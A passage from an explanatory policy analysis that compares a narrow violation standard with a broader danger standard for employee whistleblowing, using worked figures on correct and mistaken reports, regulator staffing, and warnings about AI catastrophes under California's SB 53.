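| Share of reports that are right | 40% | 25% |

The danger standard doubles the number of real dangers reported to the regulator, but it also adds four and a half mistaken reports for each additional danger. If an investigator needs two weeks to check a report, the 165 additional reports would require about seven more investigators a year. Hiring them would be well worth it if even one of the 30 additional dangers would have killed people.

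The result changes if the regulator can't hire anyone and has only enough staff to check 75 reports a year. Under the violation standard, it can check every report and finds 30 real dangers. Under the danger standard, it receives 240 reports, and checking 75 at random would find only about 19 real dangers. It would have to check 120 to find 30. A sensible regulator would start with the best-documented reports, and the shortfall would be much smaller.

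If real dangers are rarer, most reports will be mistaken even when employees judge just as well. With 10 real dangers among the 1,000 worries, the same rates of reporting would produce 6 correct reports and 198 mistaken ones, so only about 3 per cent would be right. The same may well be true of warnings about AI catastrophes. A regulator would then need experts who can quickly dismiss mistaken reports, and employees would need protection when their reports are reasonable but wrong.

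The example assumes that better protection brings more people forward, which Dyck and colleagues did not find after Sarbanes-Oxley. It also assumes that the extra reports are weaker on average. Dey and colleagues found that extra qui tam suits were not weaker, but those suits resulted from higher rewards rather than a broader definition of what employees could report. From January 2027, California will publish annual totals under SB 53 showing how many employees come forward, but researchers will also need to know how many of the warnings were right.
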